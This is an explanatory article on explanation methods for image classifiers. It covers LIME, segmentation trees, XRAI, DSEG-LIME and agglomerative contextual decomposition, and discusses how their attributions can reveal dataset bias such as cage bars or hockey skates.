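# Explaining image classifiers with segmentation trees, and using the explanations to find dataset bias

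## What is being explained: image classifiers, region trees and dataset bias

Explanation methods for image classifiers try to show which parts of a picture led a computer model to its answer, such as "dog" rather than "cat". Some methods score single pixels, while others divide the picture into regions and measure how much the answer depends on each one. A segmentation tree divides the picture at many sizes, with the whole picture at the top, large parts below it, and small patches or single pixels at the bottom. Developers of tree-based explanations claim that these explanations match the model's behaviour more closely than older methods do and make it easier for people to notice that a model has learned the wrong thing from its training data.

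### Class scores and attributions

The models in question are mostly convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes a picture through a series of layers. In each layer small filters slide across the input, and every filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern matches at each position. Early filters tend to respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger arrangements such as an ear or a wheel. The final layers condense these maps into a list of numbers and compute from it one raw score per class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

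$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With logits of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is about 0.95. Many explanation methods work on the logit instead, because probabilities saturate. If masking part of the image lowers the "dog" logit from 4 to 1.5, the probability falls to 0.62. A drop of 2.5 from a logit of 10 lowers the probability by less than 0.002, although the masking removed just as much evidence.

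An attribution is a score for how much a pixel or region contributed to the output for a class. Integrated Gradients computes one for every pixel. It starts from a blank image and fades in the real one in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how much the class score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. It then averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's values in the real and blank images. The resulting maps are detailed, but high scores are often scattered over pixels that form no recognisable shape.

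Grad-CAM uses the filter maps of a late layer in the network, usually the last convolutional one. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a ResNet, a common family of networks, those maps have only 7 by 7 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so Grad-CAM tends to produce a soft blob over the general area that mattered.

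Occlusion needs no gradients at all. The experimenter covers part of the picture with a neutral value such as grey, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, define the impact of a covered region on class $c$ as

$$\left| z_c - z_c^{\text{masked}} \right|$$

Because of the absolute value, a region that raises the class score receives the same attribution as one that lowers it by the same amount.

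The simplest form of occlusion moves a square patch across the picture. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used a patch of 14 by 14 pixels on their cat and dog photographs and moved it 7 pixels at a time. The square doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so it will often cover half an ear and a piece of wall together. A second weakness, shared by every masking method, is that some of the change in the score may come from the hole itself and not from the missing content, because pictures with grey holes are rare in training. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) addresses this by filling the hole with synthesised scenery.

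### LIME and the problem of scale

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the square patch with regions that follow the contents of the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without access to its inner workings. It became a standard tool, and the tree-based explanations are mainly a response to it.

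LIME begins with a segmentation algorithm, which divides the picture into small connected groups of similar pixels, called superpixels. If there are $d$ superpixels, a string of $d$ ones and zeros describes any masked version of the picture, with a one for each superpixel that stays visible and a zero for each that turns grey. LIME draws many such strings at random, builds the corresponding pictures and runs the classifier on every one. The default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, are 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked pictures. This is slow for a large network. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes per picture for Inception, an image classifier from Google.

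LIME then fits a linear model to the results. Write $z'$ for the string of ones and zeros, $f(z)$ for the classifier's output on the corresponding masked picture, and $w$ for a list of weights, one per superpixel. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original picture $x$ and the masked one, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of distant samples fades. Pictures with little masking count for more, since the aim is to describe the classifier near this one picture and nowhere else. To keep the answer short, LIME also limits the number of superpixels with a nonzero weight; Ribeiro and colleagues used ten in their image example. There Inception had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and the highlighted superpixels covered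 the fretboard. The label was wrong, but the reason for it was easy to understand.

A linear fit can misrepresent a classifier that responds to combinations of regions. Suppose a picture has two superpixels, a dog's head and its body, and the classifier outputs 0.8 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. If all four maskings count equally and the fit includes a constant term, the best weights are 0.4 for each region and −0.2 for the constant. The fit therefore predicts 0.2 for the head alone, where the true output is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the picture. They also note that some behaviour isn't tied to any particular region. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", hiding superpixels one after another will not reveal why. This limitation applies to any method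 that explains by region, with or without a tree.

A different limitation led to trees. LIME performs all of these steps on a single set of regions, which the segmentation algorithm fixes before the classifier processes any masked pictures. Small regions produce scattered fragments that people struggle to read, as Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues observe, while large regions hide fine details.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of this problem on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned office documents in 16 categories such as invoices, budgets and forms. Earlier studies had found that many of these scans carry identification codes specific to one category, and that networks rely on the codes instead of the rest of the page. Because a code is so small, SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, tends to merge it with the blank paper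 around it, which dilutes the code's contribution. The researchers therefore ran LIME a second time, using boxes from text-recognition software as the regions.

The text-box version ranked the identification code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. In those 15, the SLIC version ranked the code among its top five regions only five times, and in the other ten the code's average rank was about 39. This comparison favors the text boxes because it includes only documents where they succeeded, so it cannot show how often SLIC finds a code that the boxes miss. It is still good evidence that regions that fit a small cue poorly can cause it to be ranked too low.

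Cutting the page into smaller pieces doesn't by itself solve this. Telnoff and colleagues also divided the area of the page around the text boxes with finer and finer grids and checked whether repeated LIME runs on one document ranked its regions in the same order. The average rank correlation between runs fell from 0.843 with a 4-by-4 grid to 0.615 with a 30-by-10 grid. More regions mean more weights to estimate, so LIME needs many more masked pictures to give stable results.

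LIME also cannot correct a bad initial segmentation. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShapBPT* that the explanation does not feed back into the segmentation, so if the first division misses the object that matters, more sampling will not recover it. Partly covered objects and noisy images cause particular trouble, according to *LIMEcraft* (2021), which presents a tool for drawing superpixels by hand. The tool works for people who already suspect where the important region is, but is less useful to those trying to find it.

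### Segmentation trees

A segmentation tree is a set of image regions of every size, so the choice among them can be made later. For any two regions, either they share no pixels or one lies wholly inside the other, a rule that *Learning on hierarchical trees with Random Forest* (Almeida, Amsaleg and colleagues, 2026) states formally. The root is the whole image, each node splits into its children, and the leaves are single pixels or the smallest regions.

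The Binary Partition Tree, or BPT, is the simplest kind to build. In *Saliency maps on image hierarchies* (2015), the algorithm computes the similarity of all pairs of neighbouring regions, merges the most similar pair into a new region, updates the neighbours and similarities, and repeats until one region covers the image. Each merge adds a parent node above the two merged regions, so every non-leaf node has exactly two children.

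A six-pixel image is enough to show the whole process. Its pixels are in two rows of three, with grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Pixels 1, 2 and 3 form the top row, with values 20, 24 and 200, and pixels 4, 5 and 6 form the bottom row, with values 31, 90 and 210. Two regions are neighbours if they share a side, and the most similar pair is the one with the smallest difference in average grey.

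| Step | Regions that merge | Difference in average grey | New node | Its pixels | Its average grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pixels 1 and 2 | 4 | 7 | 1, 2 | 22 |
| 2 | node 7 and pixel 4 | 9 | 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 25 |
| 3 | pixels 3 and 6 | 10 | 9 | 3, 6 | 205 |
| 4 | node 8 and pixel 5 | 65 | 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 41.25 |
| 5 | nodes 10 and 9 | 163.75 | 11 (root) | all six | 95.8 |

The pixels in the dark corner merge first, then those in the bright column on the right. The mid-grey pixel 5 joins the dark region because it differs from that region by 65 and from the bright column by 115. Five merges turn six leaves into a tree of eleven nodes. In general, $n$ pixels give $2n-1$ nodes, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 100,351. Masking each node in turn would take that many runs of the network, so a practical explanation method has to leave out most of the small nodes.

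Average grey is one possible measure of similarity. Rashid and colleagues use another. For each pair of regions, they multiply the squared colour range of the region the merge would create by its area and by the square root of its perimeter, then merge the pair with the lowest product. The area term delays merges that would create large regions, which keeps the tree balanced. On the six pixels, their rule merges the bright column at step 2 and the dark corner at step 3, but the finished tree has the same shape. A real photograph takes thousands of merges, each building on earlier ones, so a different measure can produce a very different tree.

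A cut through the tree gives an ordinary flat segmentation by choosing nodes that together cover every pixel exactly once. Almeida and colleagues distinguish horizontal cuts, which take all regions at the same level, from non-horizontal cuts, which mix levels. In the example, stopping after step 3 gives a horizontal cut whose regions are node 8, node 9 and pixel 5. A non-horizontal cut might keep node 10 whole and split the bright column into pixels 3 and 6, a segmentation that never appeared during the merging. The freedom to mix levels is the main attraction for explanation. *Multiresolution hierarchy co-clustering for semantic segmentation in sequences with small variations* (2015) notes that a tree permits different resolutions in different parts of one image, for instance fine around a dog's face and coarse across the lawn.

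*A Contrario Selection of Optimal Partitions for Image Segmentation* (2013) points out that some partitions of an image do not occur in a given tree. The tree above contains nine of the 74 ways to divide the six pixels into connected regions. Pixels 4 and 5 never form a region by themselves, so if a classifier responded to exactly that pair, an explanation from this tree would have to report the two pixels separately or attribute the response to the four-pixel node 10. A tree therefore reduces LIME's problem with bad segmentations but does not remove it, because an early merge across the wrong boundary stays in the tree.

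The hierarchical watershed builds a tree differently. It starts from an edge map, an image in which each value shows how sharply the picture changes at that point, and treats the values as heights in a landscape, so smooth areas become valleys and contours become ridges. The lowest point of each valley, a local minimum, seeds a region. Regions then merge as if water were rising in the landscape. When a valley fills to its lowest pass, it spills into its neighbour and the two regions merge.

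The versions of the method differ in the order of these mergers. The algorithm gives each minimum an extinction value, the point at which its region disappears into another one, and can compute that value from the valley's area or its volume. For example, an image might contain a dog's white collar of 30 pixels behind a strong contour of height 90, and a faint stain of 300 pixels on the floor behind a contour of height 5. If the algorithm uses area, the collar disappears first because it is smaller. If it uses volume, roughly area times depth, the collar scores 2,700 and the stain 1,500, so the stain disappears first and the collar survives further up the tree. The choice of ordering can therefore affect whether a small, sharp object appears as its own region at a scale where people would notice it.

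A segmentation tree describes a single image, and each of its nodes is a set of pixels. Unlike a decision tree, it contains no tests or predictions, and each new image needs a new tree. A segmentation tree built from edges or colours carries no information about the classifier until someone masks its regions and runs the classifier. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) built a decision tree for a convolutional network. Each node stands for a "decision mode", a pattern of object parts and contributions common to many images. Nodes near the root cover the most common patterns, and each leaf covers a single image.

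### Spurious correlations and dataset bias

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not what the label means. It usually comes from dataset bias: people gathered the examples in a way that ties the feature to the label, but the tie does not hold where the classifier will be used. The identification codes on the scanned documents are such a feature.

Ordinary testing often misses such a bias, because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old archive of internet discussions. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the archive, but 57.3% on religious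 and atheist websites that the researchers had collected separately, where guessing would have scored 50%. The fault was easy to see in a list of the words that carried the most weight.

Researchers can plant a bias in a set of photographs on purpose, which gives them something to check an explanation against. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained one network on photographs of cats and on photographs of dogs in which every dog appeared with a grid, such as the bars of a cage. In a dataset like this, bars predict "dog" perfectly, so a network that responds to them will pass any test drawn from the same photographs. It may then fail on a dog in a park or label a caged cat as a dog. The experimenters know what bias they put into the data, but they still have to establish that the network picked it up, because the network could have learned to recognize dogs by other features, such as their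 muzzles and ears.

Finding such a fault can mean detecting it, which is noticing that the model relies on the wrong thing, or identifying it, which is naming that thing correctly. Suppose an explanation highlights vertical stripes next to the dog. A person who says that the network is responding to the background and not to the animal has detected the bias, and one who says that it is responding to cage bars has identified it. When Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested explanations on volunteers, they counted an answer as detection if it named either the bias or the background, so everyone who identified the bias had also detected it.

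Detecting a bias is reason enough to distrust a classifier. To repair the classifier, someone also has to identify the bias, in this case that the dataset is missing photographs of dogs without bars.

Researchers disagree about how to build the trees. A tree can follow the edges and colours of the picture, which gives regions that a person can name. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues warn that this kind of segmentation also brings in human assumptions and may not reflect what the network does. Their xAiTrees framework, which scores the regions of a tree by masking them, therefore also accepts trees built from the network's own gradients, although the regions in these trees may match nothing a person would recognise. Which kind of tree is more faithful to the model can be measured, and the answer may differ between networks. Whether either kind helps people find a bias is a separate question,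 because a person may be unable to name a region even when the network relies on it.

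## The case for grouping by what people see

Explanations of a classifier's decisions are meant for people, who see objects and parts of objects in a photograph. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, argue that someone looking at a map of pixel scores still has to figure out which property of the picture the bright pixels belong to. They prefer to score "middle-level features", such as the ears of a cat or the wings of an airplane.

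When a region is something people can name, they can also check the explanation without knowing how neural networks work. If the score for "poodle" came mainly from a wig, anyone can tell that something is wrong, because a wig is not part of a poodle. They cannot make the same check on a ragged patch that contains bits of ear, wall and floor.

Regions that come from the image alone also stay the same however badly the classifier has learned. Some explanation methods instead take their concepts from the inner layers of the classifier they are supposed to explain. In *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021) call this an "unsafe short-circuit", because an unreliable classifier may produce false concepts that look human-friendly. For someone who suspects a fault in the classifier, this independence is a better reason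 to use image-based regions than readability is.

### Passing relevance back through a hierarchy

Apicella and colleagues start with a segmentation algorithm that keeps every coarse-scale contour at all finer scales and doesn't shift contours when it merges regions. Each coarse region is therefore an exact union of finer ones. Their experiments use two or three levels of regions, with single pixels below them.

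They turn this hierarchy into a small neural network, the decoder. Its inputs are the coarsest regions, and each later layer has one unit per region of the next finer level. The weight between two units is 1 if the finer region lies inside the coarser one and 0 otherwise. The last layer uses the pixel values as its weights, so the decoder outputs the original picture when every input is 1. For the earlier six-pixel image, the inputs could be node 10 (the dark region with the mid-grey pixel) and node 9 (the bright column). Setting the input for node 9 to 0 would turn the bright column black.

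The decoder's output feeds into the classifier, which gives one long network from regions to class scores. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, then goes through this network backward. It takes the score for a class and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the regions. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the simplest form of the rule is

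$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $R$ is relevance, LRP's version of an attribution. Each region in the decoder has a single parent, and under this rule the parent receives all of its relevance. The relevance of a bird's head is therefore the sum of the relevance of its beak and its plumage. (Apicella and colleagues used a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately.) The method covers nothing with grey and needs no linear approximation of the classifier, unlike LIME. It does need access to the inside of the network, and it never measures what would happen if a region were missing.

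The user reads the result from the top down. The method selects the most relevant region at the coarsest level, then the most relevant region inside the previous one at each finer level. Apicella and colleagues tried this on a photograph that VGG16, a convolutional network, had correctly labelled as a bald eagle. The method highlighted the head at the coarse level, and the beak and the plumage of the head at the finer level.

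The examples with wrong labels are more interesting. VGG16 labelled one dog as a poodle, although it was obviously another breed, and labelled a cat as a bow tie. The explanations highlighted a wig in the first picture and the cat's head in the second, where the head was near the neck of a shirt and the rest of the body was hidden. Naming these regions makes both mistakes easy to understand. But Apicella and colleagues say only that the wig "probably" misled the classifier, and they don't report painting it out to see whether the label changed. Two well-chosen pictures also can't show how often the method finds the cause of an error.

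The correctly labelled pictures include a possible spurious correlation. For a flamingo and a pelican, the sky was the second most relevant region. VGG16 may have learned that these birds appear against the sky. The sky may also have ranked high because of its size, since a region's relevance is a sum over its pixels.

Apicella and colleagues also tested the order of the regions. They replaced regions with random noise, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the drop in the classifier's output over all the steps. On 100 photographs of animals and vehicles, the average drop was 0.732 with the hierarchy and 0.598 with a single level of regions, which is decent evidence for using several levels. LIME scored only 0.042, which would mean that removing its top regions hardly affected the classifier. I would not put much weight on such a low figure, particularly as the researchers themselves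 conclude that the two methods perform comparably.

### XRAI: ranking regions from several scales

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) at Google had a different reason for using regions. They did not trust the scores of single pixels. In *XRAI*, they tested Integrated Gradients on artificial functions of two pixels. Each function had the value 1 when both pixels were at 127 and stayed at or below 0.5 at the other grid points, so both pixels mattered equally at the peak. Integrated Gradients still sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because it averages over inputs far from the actual picture. The two scores always added up to 1, so a region's total can be more reliable than the pixel scores within it, whether or not people find regions easier to read.

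Totals also help to separate classes. Suppose a picture contains a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to a blank image raises the output for "cat" from about 0 to 1, and adding the dog afterwards lowers it to 0.6. The attributions in the dog's region then sum to −0.4. Attributions in background that doesn't affect the output sum to about zero.

XRAI segments the picture six times with the same algorithm, at scale settings from 50 to 1,200. It drops segments smaller than 20 pixels, widens the rest by 5 pixels to include their edges, and pools them. It also runs Integrated Gradients from both a black and a white starting image. With only a black starting image, black pixels always score zero, and in one example the bright background received credit but the dark body of a beetle did not.

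The method then adds segments one at a time. Let $A_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$ and $M$ the part of the picture already selected. The gain from adding segment $s$ is the average attribution of its new pixels:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

XRAI adds the segment with the largest gain, recalculates the others and continues until it has covered the picture or run out of segments. The order of selection is the ranking. Suppose a bird's head has 100 pixels with a total attribution of 5, and a larger segment covers the whole bird, with 400 pixels and a total of 12. The head comes first, because it averages 0.05 per pixel and the whole bird only 0.03. The rest of the bird then has a total of 7 over 300 pixels, about 0.023 each, and competes with the remaining segments at that value. Dividing by area prevents a large sky from ranking high just because of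 its size. (The published results come from a variant that averages over the new segment and everything selected before it.)

To evaluate the ranking, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each picture, sharpened its regions in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the classifier recovered its original output. On ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.749, against 0.575 for the same kind of Integrated Gradients without regions. Grad-CAM, which highlights soft blobs, scored 0.760. On Inception, XRAI scored 0.720, Integrated Gradients 0.601, and Grad-CAM 0.703. Grouping the pixels clearly helped, but Grad-CAM scored about as well as XRAI without precise outlines, so it is doubtful that the outlines were the reason.

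XRAI clearly outscored Grad-CAM, 0.836 to 0.742, in a test of how well the explanations matched reference outlines of the object. But the test measures agreement with people, so a correct explanation of a network that relied on the background would score badly.

XRAI's regions follow edges in the picture and often coincide with objects. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that the algorithm does not explicitly select segments that match human perception.

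### DSEG-LIME: from an airliner to its body

Colour edges often differ from object boundaries. A colour-based algorithm may cut a black-and-white dog in half and join the white half to the snow behind it. Segmentation foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge image collections to outline things in almost any picture, are meant to do better. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM). The original version was class-agnostic, according to *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), so it outlines an object without naming it, and the person looking at the region has to supply the name.

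*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses SAM to supply the regions for LIME. In one example, the network EfficientNetB4 classified a photograph as "airliner" with a probability of 0.86.

SAM first segments the whole picture from a grid of points, 32 to a side. The masks it returns have different sizes and overlap, with one for the whole airliner and others for parts of it. DSEG-LIME removes masks smaller than 500 pixels and compares the rest in pairs. For masks $s_1$ and $s_2$ it calculates

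$$\frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

which is the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$. If this share reaches a threshold, $s_2$ becomes a child of $s_1$. Suppose an engine mask has 2,000 pixels, of which 1,950 lie inside an airliner mask of 40,000. The share is 0.975, so with a threshold of 0.9 the engine becomes a child of the airliner. In the other direction the share is about 0.05, so the airliner does not become a child of the engine. A pruning step then removes redundant links, for example when a small part is connected to the airliner both directly and through a larger part.

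The first LIME pass uses only the masks directly below the root: the airliner and the other large pieces of the scene. Pixels outside these masks are added to the nearest one. LIME then runs on these regions as usual; Knab and colleagues used 256 masked pictures per explanation. The airliner received the highest weight, which matches the label and shows that no part of the surroundings mattered more.

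For the second pass, DSEG-LIME divides the airliner into its child regions and runs LIME again, and the body of the aircraft scores highest. The user chooses how many levels to go down and how many of the highest-scoring regions to split at each level.

Knab and colleagues describe the second pass in two ways. In the main text, the other large regions stay in the calculation alongside the parts of the airliner, but in the pseudocode only the parts remain. If the software follows the pseudocode, the gap-filling step attaches the whole background to the nearest parts, so the weight for the aircraft's body includes whatever the sky and the ground contributed. Anyone using the method to look for background bias should check which version they are running.

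Most of the experiments in *Beyond Pixels* stop at the first level, so their results are mainly evidence about SAM's regions and much less about the tree. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, suggests that coherent regions also allow a better approximation of the model's decision. That is a claim about faithfulness and needs to be tested separately.

### Trees and separate scales

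Only the hierarchy of Apicella and colleagues is a segmentation tree in the strict sense, with every region wholly inside its parent. XRAI uses several scales but has no tree, because a segment from one scale can cross the border of a segment from another, so there is no fixed way to go from a region to its parts. DSEG-LIME links parents to children, but its tree is approximate because the overlap threshold allows a child to extend beyond its parent.

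Methods that divide a score among the branches of a tree cannot use raw SAM masks directly because the masks do not nest or cover every part of the picture exactly once, as Rashid and colleagues note. Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the masks onto the picture from largest to smallest and then merging neighbouring regions step by step, but they leave this for future work. Explain Any Concept, an earlier method, combines SAM with Shapley values, a way to share credit that comes from game theory, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes. It uses a flat set of masks rather than a tree, so, as Rashid and colleagues note, it depends on the first segmentation just as LIME does.

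### Cues without a region of their own

The main objection is that a network may not divide a scene the way people do. Suppose a classifier responds to a curly texture that occurs on a dog, a rug and a coat. A tree that follows objects puts the three in different branches and splits the credit among them. Or suppose the classifier responds to the lower edge of a car together with the strip of road underneath. The tree then puts half of the cue in "car" and the other half in "road".

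Small cues can disappear. A 22-by-22 logo has 484 pixels, so DSEG-LIME would remove its mask and add its pixels to a neighbouring region. The identification codes that Telnoff and colleagues studied on scanned documents could disappear the same way.

Defenders answer that finer levels recover some of the detail lost at the coarse level. Their best example is a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled as a zebra with a probability of 0.17. With one level, DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal, which doesn't explain the choice of label. With two levels, it highlighted areas with zebra-like patterns. So a texture can get its own region if it covers a part that the segmentation model outlines. On an ordinary zebra, the stripes cover the entire body, and I doubt the second level would separate them from the animal. Sometimes there is no second level. SAM found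 no parts in a picture of a banana, so the explanation was the same with one level or two.

The answer also assumes that the search enters the right branch. DSEG-LIME splits only the regions that scored high on the first pass. If one part of a region raises the class score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the region scores about zero, and the method never examines either part. The top-down selection of Apicella and colleagues has the same weakness, but they plot the scores for every level, so a careful user could still notice the two parts.

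Segmentation models can also fail to divide an image into useful regions. For a photo of a hermit crab on sand of a similar colour, SAM returned the whole image as one region, while SLIC still produced segments that LIME could use. Knab and colleagues expect similar failures on images where recognising the meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

Apicella and colleagues have another answer, which doesn't use regions. They trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of faces. This network compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. The researchers then used LRP to score ten of these numbers. When they changed the two highest-scoring numbers, the rebuilt faces seemed to differ in hair length and hairstyle. In principle, this method could reveal a property of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, that no region contains. The user still has to work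 out what each number stands for by looking at altered pictures, and the autoencoder needs suitable training images.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer segmentation models can attach names to regions. SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025, takes a picture and a class name or short phrase, and returns a mask and a confidence score for whether the thing is present (*CoCo-SAM3*, 2026). Someone who suspects that a dog classifier relies on cages could enter "cage bars" and mask only those pixels. No explanation method for ordinary classifiers seems to use SAM 3 yet. SAM 3 would be better for testing a suspicion than for forming one, because somebody has to think of the phrase first. The model card in *SAM 3* (2025) recommends extra training for niche domains, which would probably include many medical and industrial images.

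SAM 3 also has trouble with some of the cues that the objection is about. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) gave it phrases for things that are not ordinary objects, such as "shadow" and "transparent object". In one picture, its mask for "shadow" also covered a dark sofa. They found that part of the model responds to many such concepts, but that a low score for whether the concept is present can block the mask. Their extension, which trains a copy of that part, scored highest among the models they compared on all seven tasks, so shadows and reflections may become easier to isolate.

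Other methods group parts of an image by features from networks that learned without labels. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, repeatedly merges similar patches until 16 to 128 regions remain. This resembles building a Binary Partition Tree with learned features instead of colour, but the method keeps only the final regions. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses a two-level hierarchy for vision transformers, a type of neural network. It divides an object into coarse parts and each of those into smaller ones, and it uses the same parts across images, so one could compare the beaks of many birds. However, it looks for these parts inside an outline of the foreground object, so a cage around a dog would probably not get its own part.

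*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) matches the parts in each picture to a gallery of annotated photographs and looks for a short explanation that covers the model's predictions on the whole dataset. This approach is attractive for finding dataset bias, which is a pattern across many pictures. But the explanations can only use parts that someone annotated, and a gallery of bird parts is unlikely to include the branch or the feeder.

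A more radical solution is to build the classifier from regions that people recognise. The network in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) divides a picture into segments that match a list of concepts, scores each segment and combines the scores into its prediction. The explanation uses the same scores as the prediction, so the two are much less likely to conflict. This approach doesn't help someone who already has a classifier and wants to know what it learned.

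## The case for grouping by what the model responds to

An explanation by regions can only assign importance to the regions in its tree. If the tree follows the outlines of objects, the explanation will be about objects and their parts even when the network relied on something else. A person looking at a street sees cars, a road and the sky, but a classifier is trained to predict correct labels, which doesn't require dividing the scene in any particular way. If the network responds to the lower edge of a car together with the road beneath it, an object tree splits that cue before anyone runs the network. Supporters of model-centric trees conclude that the network's responses should determine which pixels belong together. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues describe such a segmentation as a way to reveal the model's "vision".

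Grouping by what the model responds to would help most with cues that cross the border between two objects. It would help less with a curly texture shared by a dog, a rug and a coat, because model-centric trees also merge only neighbouring regions.

One way to build such a tree is to measure what groups of pixels contribute together. Another, which takes less computation, is to compute a gradient map and merge neighbouring pixels with similar scores.

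### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*. They describe it as the first method to explain single predictions with a hierarchy.

Contextual decomposition began with networks that read text, and extending it to convolutional networks was one of the main contributions of the 2018 paper. Singh and colleagues tested ACD on movie reviews, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But later reviews often make ACD sound like a method for text. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes contextual decomposition as splitting the input into a hierarchy of phrases. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) presents ACD as a way to combine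 groups of words, although it also mentions images.

Contextual decomposition scores a chosen group of pixels by splitting the output of every unit in the network into two parts. One part, $\beta$, is due to the group, and the other, $\gamma$, is due to everything else. The two always add up to the unit's actual output. A convolutional layer multiplies each part by its weights, which gives $B$ for the group and $G$ for the rest, and then adds a constant $b$. The method divides the constant in proportion to the sizes of $B$ and $G$, so the group's part after layer $i$ is

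$$\beta_i = B + b\,\frac{|B|}{|B| + |G|}$$

and $\gamma_i$ follows the same rule with $B$ and $G$ exchanged. Suppose the group contributes 3 to a unit, the rest of the picture contributes −1, and the constant is 0.4. The group receives three quarters of the constant, so $\beta$ is 3.3 and $\gamma$ is −0.9.

Most convolutional networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here the rule is

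$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

In the example both parts stay as they were. But if the group contributes −1 and the rest contributes 3, the group lowers the output from 3 to 2, and the rule subtracts this reduction of 1 from the rest. The new values are 0 for the group and 2 for the rest. In max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, the method finds the position of that value and keeps the two parts from there.

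The group's score is the $\beta$ of the class logit. Calculating it takes about as long as running the network once and doesn't require greying out part of the image.

Singh and colleagues arrived at these rules after an earlier version worked poorly on deep ImageNet networks. They changed how it treats constants and ReLUs, and they justify the changes partly by pointing to less noisy maps and smaller scores in areas that "should not be influencing the model's decision". That is a judgement about where a network should look, so human expectations had some influence on the method.

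ACD builds its tree from these scores. It first scores every pixel separately and puts the highest-scoring ones into the tree. Around each of these it forms candidate groups by adding one neighbouring pixel, and it ranks the candidates by how much the score rises:

$$\beta(S \cup \{j\}) - \beta(S)$$

where $S$ is the existing group and $j$ the new pixel. The best candidates enter the tree and produce candidates of their own. After a fixed number of rounds, ACD merges the remaining groups one by one with the same criterion.

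Singh and colleagues call this difference the interaction, but it also includes the new pixel's own contribution. If a group scores 3, a pixel scores 2 alone and the two together score 5, the difference is 5 − 3 = 2, even though the group and the pixel don't interact. ACD therefore grows toward pixels that matter by themselves as well as pixels that matter only together with the group.

On ImageNet, the process starts from 14-by-14 superpixels because starting from single pixels would take too long. These superpixels are square blocks, so the finest boundaries don't depend on the picture or the network. A cue smaller than a block, such as the identification codes on scanned documents, would still share a block with its surroundings.

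The most persuasive example is a hockey photograph that VGG-16 labelled "puck". ACD found one patch on the puck and another on a player's skates. The score for "puck" rose clearly above those of the other leading classes only when the two patches merged. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat skates as strong evidence for pucks, which they describe as dataset bias. An object tree would probably have joined the skates to the player and the puck to the ice, with no node for the skates and puck together. But this is only one picture, and the researchers don't report testing their conclusion by covering the skates.

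They also ran a small study in which eleven graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, used explanations to pick the more accurate of two networks. The weaker ImageNet network was a copy with 0.8% of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. ACD was the only method with which the students did better than guessing on ImageNet, but its lead over the other methods was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. On MNIST it did about as well as the others. The students also ranked ACD highest for how much it made them trust the ImageNet model, a statistically significant difference. But trust is a poor measure of faithfulness, because an explanation can increase trust just by looking sensible.

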